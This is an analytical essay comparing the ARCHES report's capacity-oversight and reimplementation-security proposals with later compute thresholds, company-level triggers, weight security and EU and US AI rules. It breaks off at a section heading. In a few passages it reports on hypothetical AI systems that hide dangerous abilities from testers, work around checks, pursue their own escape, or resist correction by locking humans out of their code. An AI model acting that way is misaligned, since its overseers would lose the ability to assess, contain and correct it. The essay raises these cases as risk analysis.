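# Two ARCHES Proposals of 2020, Capacity Oversight and Reimplementation Security, Compared with Later Compute Thresholds and Weight Security

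## What ARCHES proposed in 2020

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a report on how technical AI research might lower the chance of human extinction. Andrew Critch was then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"*, 2020), and the PDF is dated 11 June. The report covers 29 research directions. For each one, Critch and Krueger explain how the work could help prevent a catastrophe, identify existing research to build on, and consider how the same work could do harm.

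Two of the 29 research directions in ARCHES concern who can build very powerful AI and who can change it afterwards. Direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", covers what a research group would need to build such a system, so that outsiders know when to start watching. Direction 28, "reimplementation security", covers how to stop people from modifying or rebuilding a system in ways that endanger everyone else. Governments and AI companies have since made rules on both matters, which can be compared with the proposals.

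Critch and Krueger say they are not arguing that extinction from AI is likely, and they rank none of the 29 research directions above the others. On his page for *ARCHES* (2020), Critch calls the report "very far from an authoritative or final statement" and says it aims to show how many kinds of AI research bear on human survival and to introduce the concept of prepotent AI. Capacity oversight and reimplementation security both depend on that concept.

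### Prepotent AI

An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. The change must also be one that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed that they should. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. A system can also become prepotent after it is deployed, such as a product that acquires this power after a year on sale.

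The condition about size, taken alone, roughly matches what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, called transformative AI. Unstoppability is what Critch and Krueger add. They also wanted a lower bar than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A system could become unstoppable without being good at everything, and they name three abilities that might be enough:

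- Technological autonomy: the system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research. It could then build prepotent systems, or expand its own industrial activity until humans could no longer contend with it.
- Replication speed: the system copies itself and uses up resources faster than civilization can respond. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system.
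- Social acumen: the system manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, quickly or by degrees. The historical parallel the authors offer is the part that one man's speeches played in bringing about the Holocaust.

CHAI's announcement called the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable." ARCHES makes the milder claim that a prepotent system would probably kill everyone if nobody had worked to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food, and most large, irreversible changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range. ARCHES does not claim to know how much safety work would be enough.

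This definition is awkward for a regulator because it describes what a system does to the world, and by the time anyone can observe that, nobody can stop it. Testing the system beforehand also has a weakness, which Critch and Krueger call "unrecognized prepotence". A developer's selection process might inadvertently favour systems that conceal the abilities humans would find dangerous, or a system that can plan might work around the checks. A system would have a harder time disguising how much hardware is in a building, which is a good reason to start, as Direction 26 does, with the builders and what they have.

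### Many humans and many systems

ARCHES groups its 29 research directions by how many humans and how many AI systems take part in delegation, its term for humans handing AI systems something they want done. An institution can count as a "single" human if it is united enough to act as one.

| Who delegates to what | Directions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| One human to one system | 1–12 | Transparency and explainability |
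| One human to several systems | 13–20 | Human-compatible ethics learning |
| Several humans to one system | 21–25 | Privacy for operating committees |
| Several humans to several systems | 26–29 | Capacity oversight criteria; reimplementation security |

Within each group, ARCHES distinguishes between the human abilities to comprehend a system, to instruct it, and to control it when comprehension and instruction fail. Direction 26 comes under comprehension. If one company owns a system that affects a second company or a government, the outsider needs a way to learn how the system works without exposing the owner's secrets. Direction 28 comes under control, because one party may alter a system in a way that disrupts its interactions with other parties' systems.

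Making one AI system obey one person is already hard, but ARCHES also considers cases with many people and many systems. It does so because of its multiplicity thesis, which holds that these cases will arise soon after someone can delegate effectively to a single powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree over how to use the system. The creators will also have strong commercial reasons to sell copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to reproduce it. These last two pressures lead directly to the problem in Direction 28.

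ARCHES argues that technical preparation should begin before a crisis, and Directions 26 and 28 are part of that preparation. It also considers the possibility that people will solve the problem when the time comes. In support, it cites the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, it cites the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted to produce a sudden collapse. ARCHES does not say which precedent fits AI better.

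### Direction 26: when outsiders should step in

In Direction 26, ARCHES calls for "quantitative and qualitative criteria" describing the capacities that might be "necessary or sufficient" for a research group to develop a prepotent system. A group that met the criteria would have to register and submit to audits, so that outsiders could assess the safety and ethics of systems that would otherwise stay private. ARCHES does not specify who would conduct the audits or what would happen to a group that failed one.

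Oversight could be triggered at the amount of a resource necessary to build a prepotent system or at the amount sufficient to build one. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody could build such a system with less than 100 units and anybody could with 10,000. A trigger at 100 would cover every dangerous group, along with many harmless ones. A trigger at 10,000 would cover only groups that could build the system, but would miss a skilled team that needed only 5,000. Someone who mainly fears extinction should want the trigger near the necessary amount, while someone who mainly fears excessive regulation should want it near the sufficient amount. Critch and Krueger call for research on both amounts and don't choose between them.

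Many people would want oversight to begin far below prepotence, while others think that too much oversight holds back useful science. ARCHES does not settle this disagreement, but suggests that both sides could accept that a group able to build and deploy a prepotent system should not be working unobserved. It expresses the hope that this could lead to worldwide limits. The agreement is real but limited, because nearly everyone can accept it only by leaving out the hard part, which is deciding from the outside whether a particular group has that ability.

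ARCHES mentions large amounts of data, communication bandwidth and processing power as candidate measures. Lawmakers later took up processing power in the form of compute thresholds. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need more than three years to do that many. Direction 26 contains no FLOP figure and does not single out processing power as the best of the three measures.

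Criteria would serve a larger purpose, which is to sort computing activities into four classes:

1. activities that everyone should regard as obviously safe;
2. activities that call for precautions the developer applies itself;
3. potentially dangerous developments that need oversight by a third-party regulator;
4. activities that nobody may undertake under any conditions, such as building a prepotent system that humanity would not survive.

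This list doesn't quite match the definition before it, because the criteria describe a group's resources rather than the activities that define the classes. A company with an immense computing cluster may use it for weather forecasts, for example. An overseer can use capacity to decide whom to ask, but somebody still has to look at the activity before classifying it.

ARCHES uses two quite different analogies. The first is American farming, where many duties begin only once a farm passes some measured size. ARCHES cites an EPA page, *Laws and Regulations that Apply to Your Agricultural Operation by Farm Activity*, that lists many examples. A farm that stores more than 2,500 gallons of oil above ground, and could plausibly spill it into a river or lake, must prepare a spill prevention plan, which in some cases the farmer may certify personally. If it stores at least a million gallons and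 certain other harm factors are present, it must submit a response plan to the EPA. A farm that supplies drinking water from its own source to 25 people, or through 15 connections, for more than 59 days a year will probably have to test it for bacteria and nitrate.

Rules like these use something easy to count, such as gallons, instead of something hard to predict, such as pollution. The oil rules have two steps that resemble classes 2 and 3 of the list. At the lower amount the farmer makes their own plan, and at the higher amount the agency is involved. According to the same page, construction work that disturbs an acre or more needs a stormwater permit. Work on a smaller site also needs one if the site belongs to a larger common plan, which prevents builders from avoiding the permit by splitting a big job into small ones. Direction 26 has no equivalent provision, though a rule that counts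 computing power would need one.

The second analogy is to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013), which dates from the time of the edition that ARCHES cites, lists six categories of experiment, and NIH (2024) still has six. The strictest category covers experiments that need approval from both the NIH Director and a local biosafety committee, such as deliberately giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control it. Lower categories include experiments that need only the local committee's approval, then those that only require notifying the committee as work begins, and finally those that are exempt.

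The NIH guidelines depend on the experiment and how dangerous its product might be, and hardly at all on the size of the laboratory. NIH concedes that risk assessment "is ultimately a subjective process". Any institution that takes NIH funds for such work must follow the guidelines in all its projects of this kind, including those funded by others. A similar condition would have little effect on a private AI company funded by investors. The farm rules use a trigger that is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, while the biology rules use one that is more closely related to danger but requires expert judgment in every case. ARCHES cites both, along with a US advisory board's 2016 recommendations on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, but doesn't say which model AI should follow.

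#### The research they wanted

To learn what it takes to build a prepotent system without building one, Critch and Krueger propose starting with games. Researchers would measure how processing speed, memory and parallel computation affect the ability of different kinds of algorithm to beat humans or other programs. AI developers already took such measurements routinely in 2020. A second source of data would be generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, such as fake photographs, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training goes wrong if the detector gets too good too early, so engineers limit the computation they allow it.

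ARCHES aims to derive general laws from cases like these that predict when a contest between a fast learner and a much slower one will settle into a state that strongly favours the fast one. With such laws, researchers could replace the slow learner with a computational model of human thinking and estimate the resources at which an AI system would learn too quickly for society to adapt. The last step is a mathematical theory that researchers could use to predict, without running the contest, when one system will dominate another.

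Such a theory might be useful long before prepotent AI is close. ARCHES defines a "relative" version of prepotence, in which one human group's technology makes that group prepotent relative to another, and imagines a treaty against building AI that has this effect. People could then use the same mathematics to estimate what a wholly non-human system would need to dominate humanity.

The proposal is coherent and its early steps are easy to start, but its middle step extrapolates from games to human society. A board game has fixed rules, a score and few players, and a fast learner's advantage shows up in the results within hours. Human society has none of these features, and two of the three routes to prepotence, self-replication and the manipulation of nations, have little in common with winning a game. ARCHES describes no intermediate experiment that would show whether a law found in games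 holds outside them.

#### Three side effects

ARCHES lists three ways this research could backfire. One is that experiments on relative prepotence, by repeatedly selecting systems that dominate their opponents, might produce systems whose winning behavior carries over to the whole world. Another is that published results could tell malicious people exactly what to acquire, so ARCHES advises some discretion about who receives them. This advice conflicts with the purpose of the work, because a rule that companies must obey has to state the threshold at which it applies.

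The third warning in ARCHES is that if a limit on computing capacity is published, many groups may acquire just less than the amount that would oblige them to register, much as most drivers settle at or very near a posted speed limit. ARCHES suggests anticipating this when setting the criteria. If real danger begins at some quantity, the threshold has to be far enough below it that many developers just under the threshold would still be safe. A lower threshold also requires more harmless groups to register, and without an estimate of where danger begins, nobody can say how large the margin should be.

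### Direction 28: keeping systems from being altered or copied

Direction 28 compares an AI system in a position of trust to an employee, Bob, who can make large payments from his employer's bank account. The employer hopes that no outsider could get the money simply by drugging Bob to distort his judgment, and some institutions test their staff for drugs partly for this reason. Similarly, somebody might modify the AI system until it no longer respects the limits that made it safe to trust.

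Critch and Krueger suggest that if people could modify or scale up a system until it threatened public safety, its makers should obfuscate its code before sharing it with the public, putting in effort that matches the risk. Obfuscated code does the same job as the original, but readers cannot easily work out how. They also suggest that when many engineers work on a system that is close to prepotence, the engineers should be able to run experiments and make changes without being able to read the full source code. Finally, they suggest closely monitoring, and in many cases restricting, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer the software of such systems.

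Obfuscation is for products already in public hands, while limits on reading the code guard against a developer's own staff. ARCHES covers theft by outsiders most fully in a separate discussion of how a dangerous system might get out against its developers' wishes. Its hypothetical scenarios include hackers stealing the code base, a military or terrorist group taking it by force, and a running copy of the system adopting its own release as a goal and finding a way to achieve it.

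Hardware monitoring connects the two directions, and ARCHES refers back to Direction 26 at this point. A register of large computing centres could in principle serve both. However, running or adjusting a finished system generally takes far less computing than creating it, so monitoring designed only to detect people building systems would miss many who copy them.

ARCHES points to existing work on program obfuscation and says a good start would be to find techniques that suit machine learning systems without slowing them down much. Cloud companies could use machine learning to detect intruders. Investigators might find large private stocks of hardware by adapting the software that firms use to monitor supply chains and forecast demand. These ideas all come from neighbouring fields, and ARCHES offers much less of a research programme here than for capacity oversight.

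ARCHES notes that two ideas from its other research directions might also help with reimplementation security. Under ethics learning, it suggests that a system's loyalties could be harder to change if they grew out of the whole history of the people and institutions that made it, rather than from a simple setting for whom to serve. Under a direction about copies of AI systems, it suggests that a system aware that it might be running on a hacker's computer could take extra precautions before a drastic act, such as shutting down part of a power grid. Both ideas would rely on the system's own dispositions for protection rather than on restricting access to it.

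ARCHES's main warning about Direction 28 is that a powerful AI system that resisted correction could use the same techniques to keep every human from repairing its code, and that AI-based malware might make it extremely hard to restore an infected machine to a clean state. Direction 28 is also in tension with Direction 26, since it uses obfuscation to prevent outsiders from understanding public systems, while Direction 26 is supposed to let outsiders understand private ones. The two are compatible only if auditors receive a kind of access that everybody else lacks. ARCHES acknowledges in general terms that the motivations for some directions may be directly at odds with others.

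#### Code and weights

Direction 28 refers to code, source code and software components, which seems odd today. The code that defines the network accounts for only a small part of a modern AI model's value. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training, of which a large model has billions or more. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers now treat the weights as the thing to guard, and RAND, a research organisation, has since defined security levels for protecting them.

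Hiding code would not have the same effect. Obfuscation relies on an attacker having to understand a program before changing it. A neural network is hard to understand even for its makers, but anyone who has the weights can change its behaviour by training it a little more, without knowing how it works. Critch and Krueger come closest to addressing this in Direction 25, on sharing control of a system among several parties, where they cite work on splitting a trained AI system into components that different parties hold. This might suit cases where training is very expensive, but they do not apply the idea to Direction 28. "Code" could generously be read as shorthand for the whole system, and the use of "code base" in the passage on theft supports that reading. The suggested methods do not support it, because they come from the protection of ordinary software.

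### Four tests

Each of the two proposals faces the same four tests, and the grade on each is yes, in part or no.

The test of need is whether people responsible for AI later found that they had the problem Critch and Krueger described. A yes requires laws or company policies that address the problem for broadly the reason given in 2020. The test of the instrument is whether the tool these people adopted is one that ARCHES names. Need and instrument are graded separately because a proposal can identify a real need but name the wrong tool, as the gap between code and weights shows. The test of the research is whether anybody carried out the programme that ARCHES sketched. A different line of work that arrived at a similar result earns "in part" at most.

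The last test, whether the predicted side effects appeared, is the hardest to grade fairly. If nobody finds developers clustering just under a threshold, the warning may have been mistaken, lawmakers may have heeded it, or the threshold may not have been in force long enough. Some warnings, such as the one about a system that blocks its own repair, also assume a kind of AI that did not exist in 2020. A "no" on this test is therefore weaker evidence against ARCHES than a "no" on the others.

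None of the four grades, however good, is evidence that anybody acted on what Critch and Krueger wrote. Legislators could do roughly what a 2020 report described a few years later without having read it, because the same facts may lead different people to the same idea. A report can also shape policy and still get the details wrong.

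## What a trigger for oversight can measure

Direction 26 is to identify what would be necessary, or sufficient, for a research group to build a prepotent system. Groups mainly need chips, data and skilled people, and they can often make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Four hypothetical groups show how this substitution complicates a trigger for oversight. Suppose that nobody can build a dangerous system with fewer than 2,000 chips, or without a large and varied stock of data. Suppose also that any competent team can do it with that data and 20,000 chips, while an exceptional team needs only 3,000.

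| Group | Chips | Data | Team | Could build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, a technology company | 50,000 | Large and varied | Competent | Yes |
| Birch, a start-up | 3,000 | Large and varied | Exceptional | Yes |
| Cedar, a weather service | 30,000 | Weather records only | Competent | No |
| Elm, a university laboratory | 200 | Large and varied | Exceptional | No |

Having at least 2,000 chips is a necessary condition. A trigger at that number covers Ash, Birch and Cedar, so it misses nobody dangerous, but the weather service has to register and submit to audits. Having 20,000 chips, the data and a competent team together is a sufficient condition. A trigger on that combination covers only Ash, which spares harmless organizations from registering but leaves Birch unmonitored.

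Suppose an official who cannot inspect data or judge staff keeps only the chip count from the sufficient condition and registers everyone with 20,000 chips. That rule covers Ash and Cedar but not Birch, so it includes a group that isn't dangerous and misses one that is. A chip count can be a necessary condition on its own, but it is rarely a sufficient one, because chips without data or skill build nothing. A regulator who can measure only one resource can therefore try to cover every dangerous group, but cannot expect to cover only those. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think real AI thresholds could come to make both mistakes as the technology changes.

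Adding measurements improves both triggers. If the 2,000-chip trigger also requires a large stock of data, it no longer covers Cedar but still covers Ash and Birch. If the sufficient trigger can also be met by 3,000 chips, the data and an exceptional team, it covers Birch. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest alternatives of this sort for deciding which companies need outside audits, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers. They also consider letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would release Cedar after a short exchange. But somebody still has to judge whether a team is exceptional, and there is no unit for measuring that.

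The harm from a mistake also depends on the duty the trigger imposes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend pairing crude measures with light, provisional duties and keeping heavier duties for better measures. Direction 26 mentions registration and auditing together, though registration burdens a harmless group far less. Registration could begin near the necessary amount and audits nearer the sufficient amount.

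### The group, the cluster and the model

Critch and Krueger wrote of the capacities of "any given research group", so their criteria concern what a group could build. Later rules often apply to something else, such as a computing cluster (a set of chips wired together), based on how much computing it could do, or a model, based on how much computing went into making it.

The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, used both. Companies had to report models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Heim and Koessler note that the cluster rule applied to anyone who possessed such machines, whether they used them to train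 models or only to run finished ones.

The threshold for models is a total number of operations, while the threshold for clusters is a rate. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the 10^26 in a vetoed Californian bill as operations "per second", which is a million times the executive order's threshold for clusters. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument, but it would matter a great deal in a statute.

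The three units also don't correspond one to one in practice. A group can own several clusters, or rent computing time without owning any. One cluster can serve hundreds of groups, and its owner may know little about what they do with it. A group can train many models, each below a threshold, and use them together.

### Why training compute became the usual measure

A regulator who wants to act before a system exists needs a measure that developers can know beforehand. They can calculate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and they plan large runs carefully because the runs are so expensive. Abilities are harder to use because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, developers often learn of them only after training or even after release. Heim and Koessler estimated the price of the final training run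 at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, leaving out salaries and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range exempts most universities and small companies.

Compute is also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues note that chips can be counted and locked away, while anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. Large clusters also need big buildings, cooling, permits and a lot of electricity. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures do not show what the machines are doing. Outsiders could in principle check compute through the companies that rent it out, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes what can go wrong when companies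 decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, very few concluded that it did.

None of this would matter if compute had no connection with ability. The evidence for a connection came from scaling laws. In 2020, the year of ARCHES, Kaplan and colleagues measured how well language models of different sizes predicted the next word of a text. The prediction error fell smoothly as the model, its training data and its compute grew. In its simplest form:

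error ∝ compute^(−a)

where *a* is a small positive number. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same proportion. If *a* were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase would cut it by about 11%, however large the model already was. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curves had a different shape, but, as Sastry and colleagues note, the returns to scale were still strong.

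Lower error in predicting words is only indirectly linked to danger. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with error, error with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Error can fall smoothly while the ability to do a particular task seems to appear suddenly, and the risk depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it used only as an initial filter, after which somebody examines the model itself. *The California Report* reaches much the same conclusion.

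Direction 26 would also need a link from abilities to prepotence, and nobody has a curve relating the two. Critch and Krueger hoped for laws that predict when one learner will dominate another. A scaling law describes how one learner improves at a fixed task, which is easier to measure but less useful for deciding how much capacity is too much.

### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers determine training compute:

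training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If a chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second runs at 35% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would therefore need about 3,300 of these chips for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 would need about 33,000.

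A speed of 10^15 is close to that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, when it works on numbers stored in 16 bits. Its predecessor, the A100, manages 3.12 × 10^14. The newer B200 reaches roughly 2.5 × 10^15. With the same 35% and 100 days, the numbers of chips change as follows:

| Chip | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 10,600 | 106,000 |
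| Round figure, close to the H100 | 10^15 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| B200 | about 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,300 | 13,200 |

Two generations of hardware cut the number of chips needed by a factor of eight. A criterion based on the number of chips a group has would soon be out of date, so it would have to use their combined speed instead. A criterion in FLOP avoids this problem, but more groups can afford to reach it as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

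Utilization makes a large difference to compute estimates, and outsiders rarely know it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, but that is at top speed. At 35% utilization, it would perform 6.6 × 10^19. Their estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run assumes that each H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, 33,000 chips for 100 days would cost about $140 million, so they seem to assume about twice the 35% utilization used here.

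The same calculation shows how visible a run would be. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts as the power draw of a server with eight H100s. A cluster of 33,000 chips would draw about 42 megawatts before cooling and networking, and one of 3,300 would draw about 4. A 10^26 run on this hardware is hard to disguise, but a 10^25 run is much less conspicuous.

A group with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer. At 10^26 FLOP, 33,000 H100s would take 100 days and 3,300 would take 1,000. A criterion for what a group "could build" therefore needs a deadline, which Direction 26 does not mention. The executive order's thresholds for models and clusters are mismatched for a related reason. Its cluster rule began at 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 chips at a rounded 10^15 each, and at 35% utilization such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 33 days. The 33,000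 chips that would take 100 days have a combined peak speed of only 3.3 × 10^19 operations per second, so a developer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster a third of the reportable size.

The formula also leaves open which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because in the large cases they knew of, later adjustments usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total, with many observers expecting more. They also ask whether to include computing used to make artificial training data, or used in a run that crashes and restarts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, answer that such exclusions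 would let developers deliberately omit substantial parts of their work.

Heim and Koessler think that the exact method hardly matters while the largest runs grow fourfold every year. That is fair for developers far above or below the threshold, but it does not help with those just under it, whom Critch and Krueger had in mind when they compared compute limits to speed limits.

### The group that trains nothing

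A fifth group, Fir, owns 33,000 H100s, has plenty of data and a competent team, and rents all its machines to other companies. It has never trained a model, but by the arithmetic above it could train a 10^26 model in 100 days. The criteria in ARCHES would cover Fir because they concern capacity. A model-based threshold would not apply until Fir trained a model or, at the earliest, planned to, and the regulator might then have only the length of the training run to respond. On the other hand, Fir has done nothing wrong, and most companies like it never will.

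Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, make the best-developed case for regulating groups. They propose applying AI law to large developers as companies, and offer a sample trigger of more than $1 billion spent on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or planned for the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. That list changes slowly, so lawmakers would have to revise this trigger less often than one based on how models are made. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to a model's ability, since developers keep finding other ways to improve their models.

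They also think the law cannot simply name dangerous abilities as its trigger. Researchers disagree about how to measure these abilities, which may emerge in the middle of training. A company whose duties began when it found a dangerous ability would also have a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a stronger argument about what the law should cover once it applies, which is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that a company guarded badly, or a new employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also own a capable model that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of management can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with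 drug makers, whose pills rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found.

This proposal uses the same unit as Direction 26 but tests how much a company spends on AI research. Under the sample wording, it would cover neither Fir nor Birch. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a trigger based only on compute spending, which might cover Fir in a year when it bought chips.

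A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat connected firms as one, as with the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. American stormwater rules deal similarly with builders who divide a site. This answer seems good enough for the largest firms.

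Birch is the harder case. *The California Report*, which appeared shortly before the Carnegie paper, warns against generic developer-level thresholds because small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. It also warns that such thresholds may cover big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A trigger based only on AI research spending mostly avoids the second problem but does not address the first. Arnold and Bernardo likewise prefer to combine compute with other measures, because they think the special difficulties of these models come from the models themselves and not from their developers, who vary a great deal.

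Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own, which seems right. American states have mixed the two approaches. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California defines a frontier model by its compute and keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

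Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to the Carnegie paper in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which company-level rules would cover. They agree that organisations matter and treat company-level rules as a foundation for others. They object that these rules work badly where nobody in particular is responsible, as with open-weight models, that licensing could protect established firms from competitors, and that compliance could turn into paperwork. The licensing objection is weaker against a $1 billion trigger, which leaves small firms alone. The open-weight objection is more serious, because supervising a company does little to control what other people do with a model once its weights are published.

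Goemans and colleagues would add other kinds of oversight, including monitoring by cloud computing companies, which would make the cluster a unit of oversight again. They admit that such monitoring faces large legal, technical and commercial obstacles, including customers' privacy.

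## Compute thresholds in European and American law

By December 2026 the European Union, the US federal government and three American states had made rules for the most powerful AI models. Most of these rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but the newest federal order uses a test of ability instead.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
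|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a guideline | Document the model and summarise its training data | AI Office of the European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | AI Office | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
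| US Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters at 10^20 per second | Report to the federal government | Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber abilities | None; developers may offer early access | National Security Agency | In force since June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
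| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State authorities | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | The same, plus outside audits | Independent auditors and the state | Enacted in 2026; audits begin in 2028 |

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act contains one compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published shortly before the chapter took effect.

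The lower threshold helps a developer decide whether it has a general-purpose model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission first proposed 10^22 and later raised the figure. Even 10^23 is low. Training at that scale takes 33 chips like the H100 100 days at 35% utilization, or about $140,000 in rent at $1.80 per chip-hour. The duties are correspondingly light. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that it is not binding, so a developer could argue that its model falls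 on the other side of the threshold.

The upper threshold concerns "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can contest this presumption but bears the burden of proof.

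Under *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their compute before they start the main training run. The duty to notify can therefore begin before the model exists, which is when Critch and Krueger wanted outsiders to start paying attention.

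When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Some models that take a lot of compute to train are harmless, and this narrow exception addresses that weakness of compute thresholds.

For models below 10^25, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must then consider a list of criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces from Annex XIII of the Act:

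- the number of parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) in the model;
- the quality or size of its training data;
- its training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on tests of ability, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
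- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria concern how widely a model is used rather than how capable it is, and they reflect a worry that a widely used model could do widespread damage. Direction 26 instead concerns what a single system could do wherever its makers run it.

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission's August notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), does not mention any model that entered the category by decision instead of by compute. It reports that the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so the panel had had little opportunity to raise an alert.

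#### Which operations count

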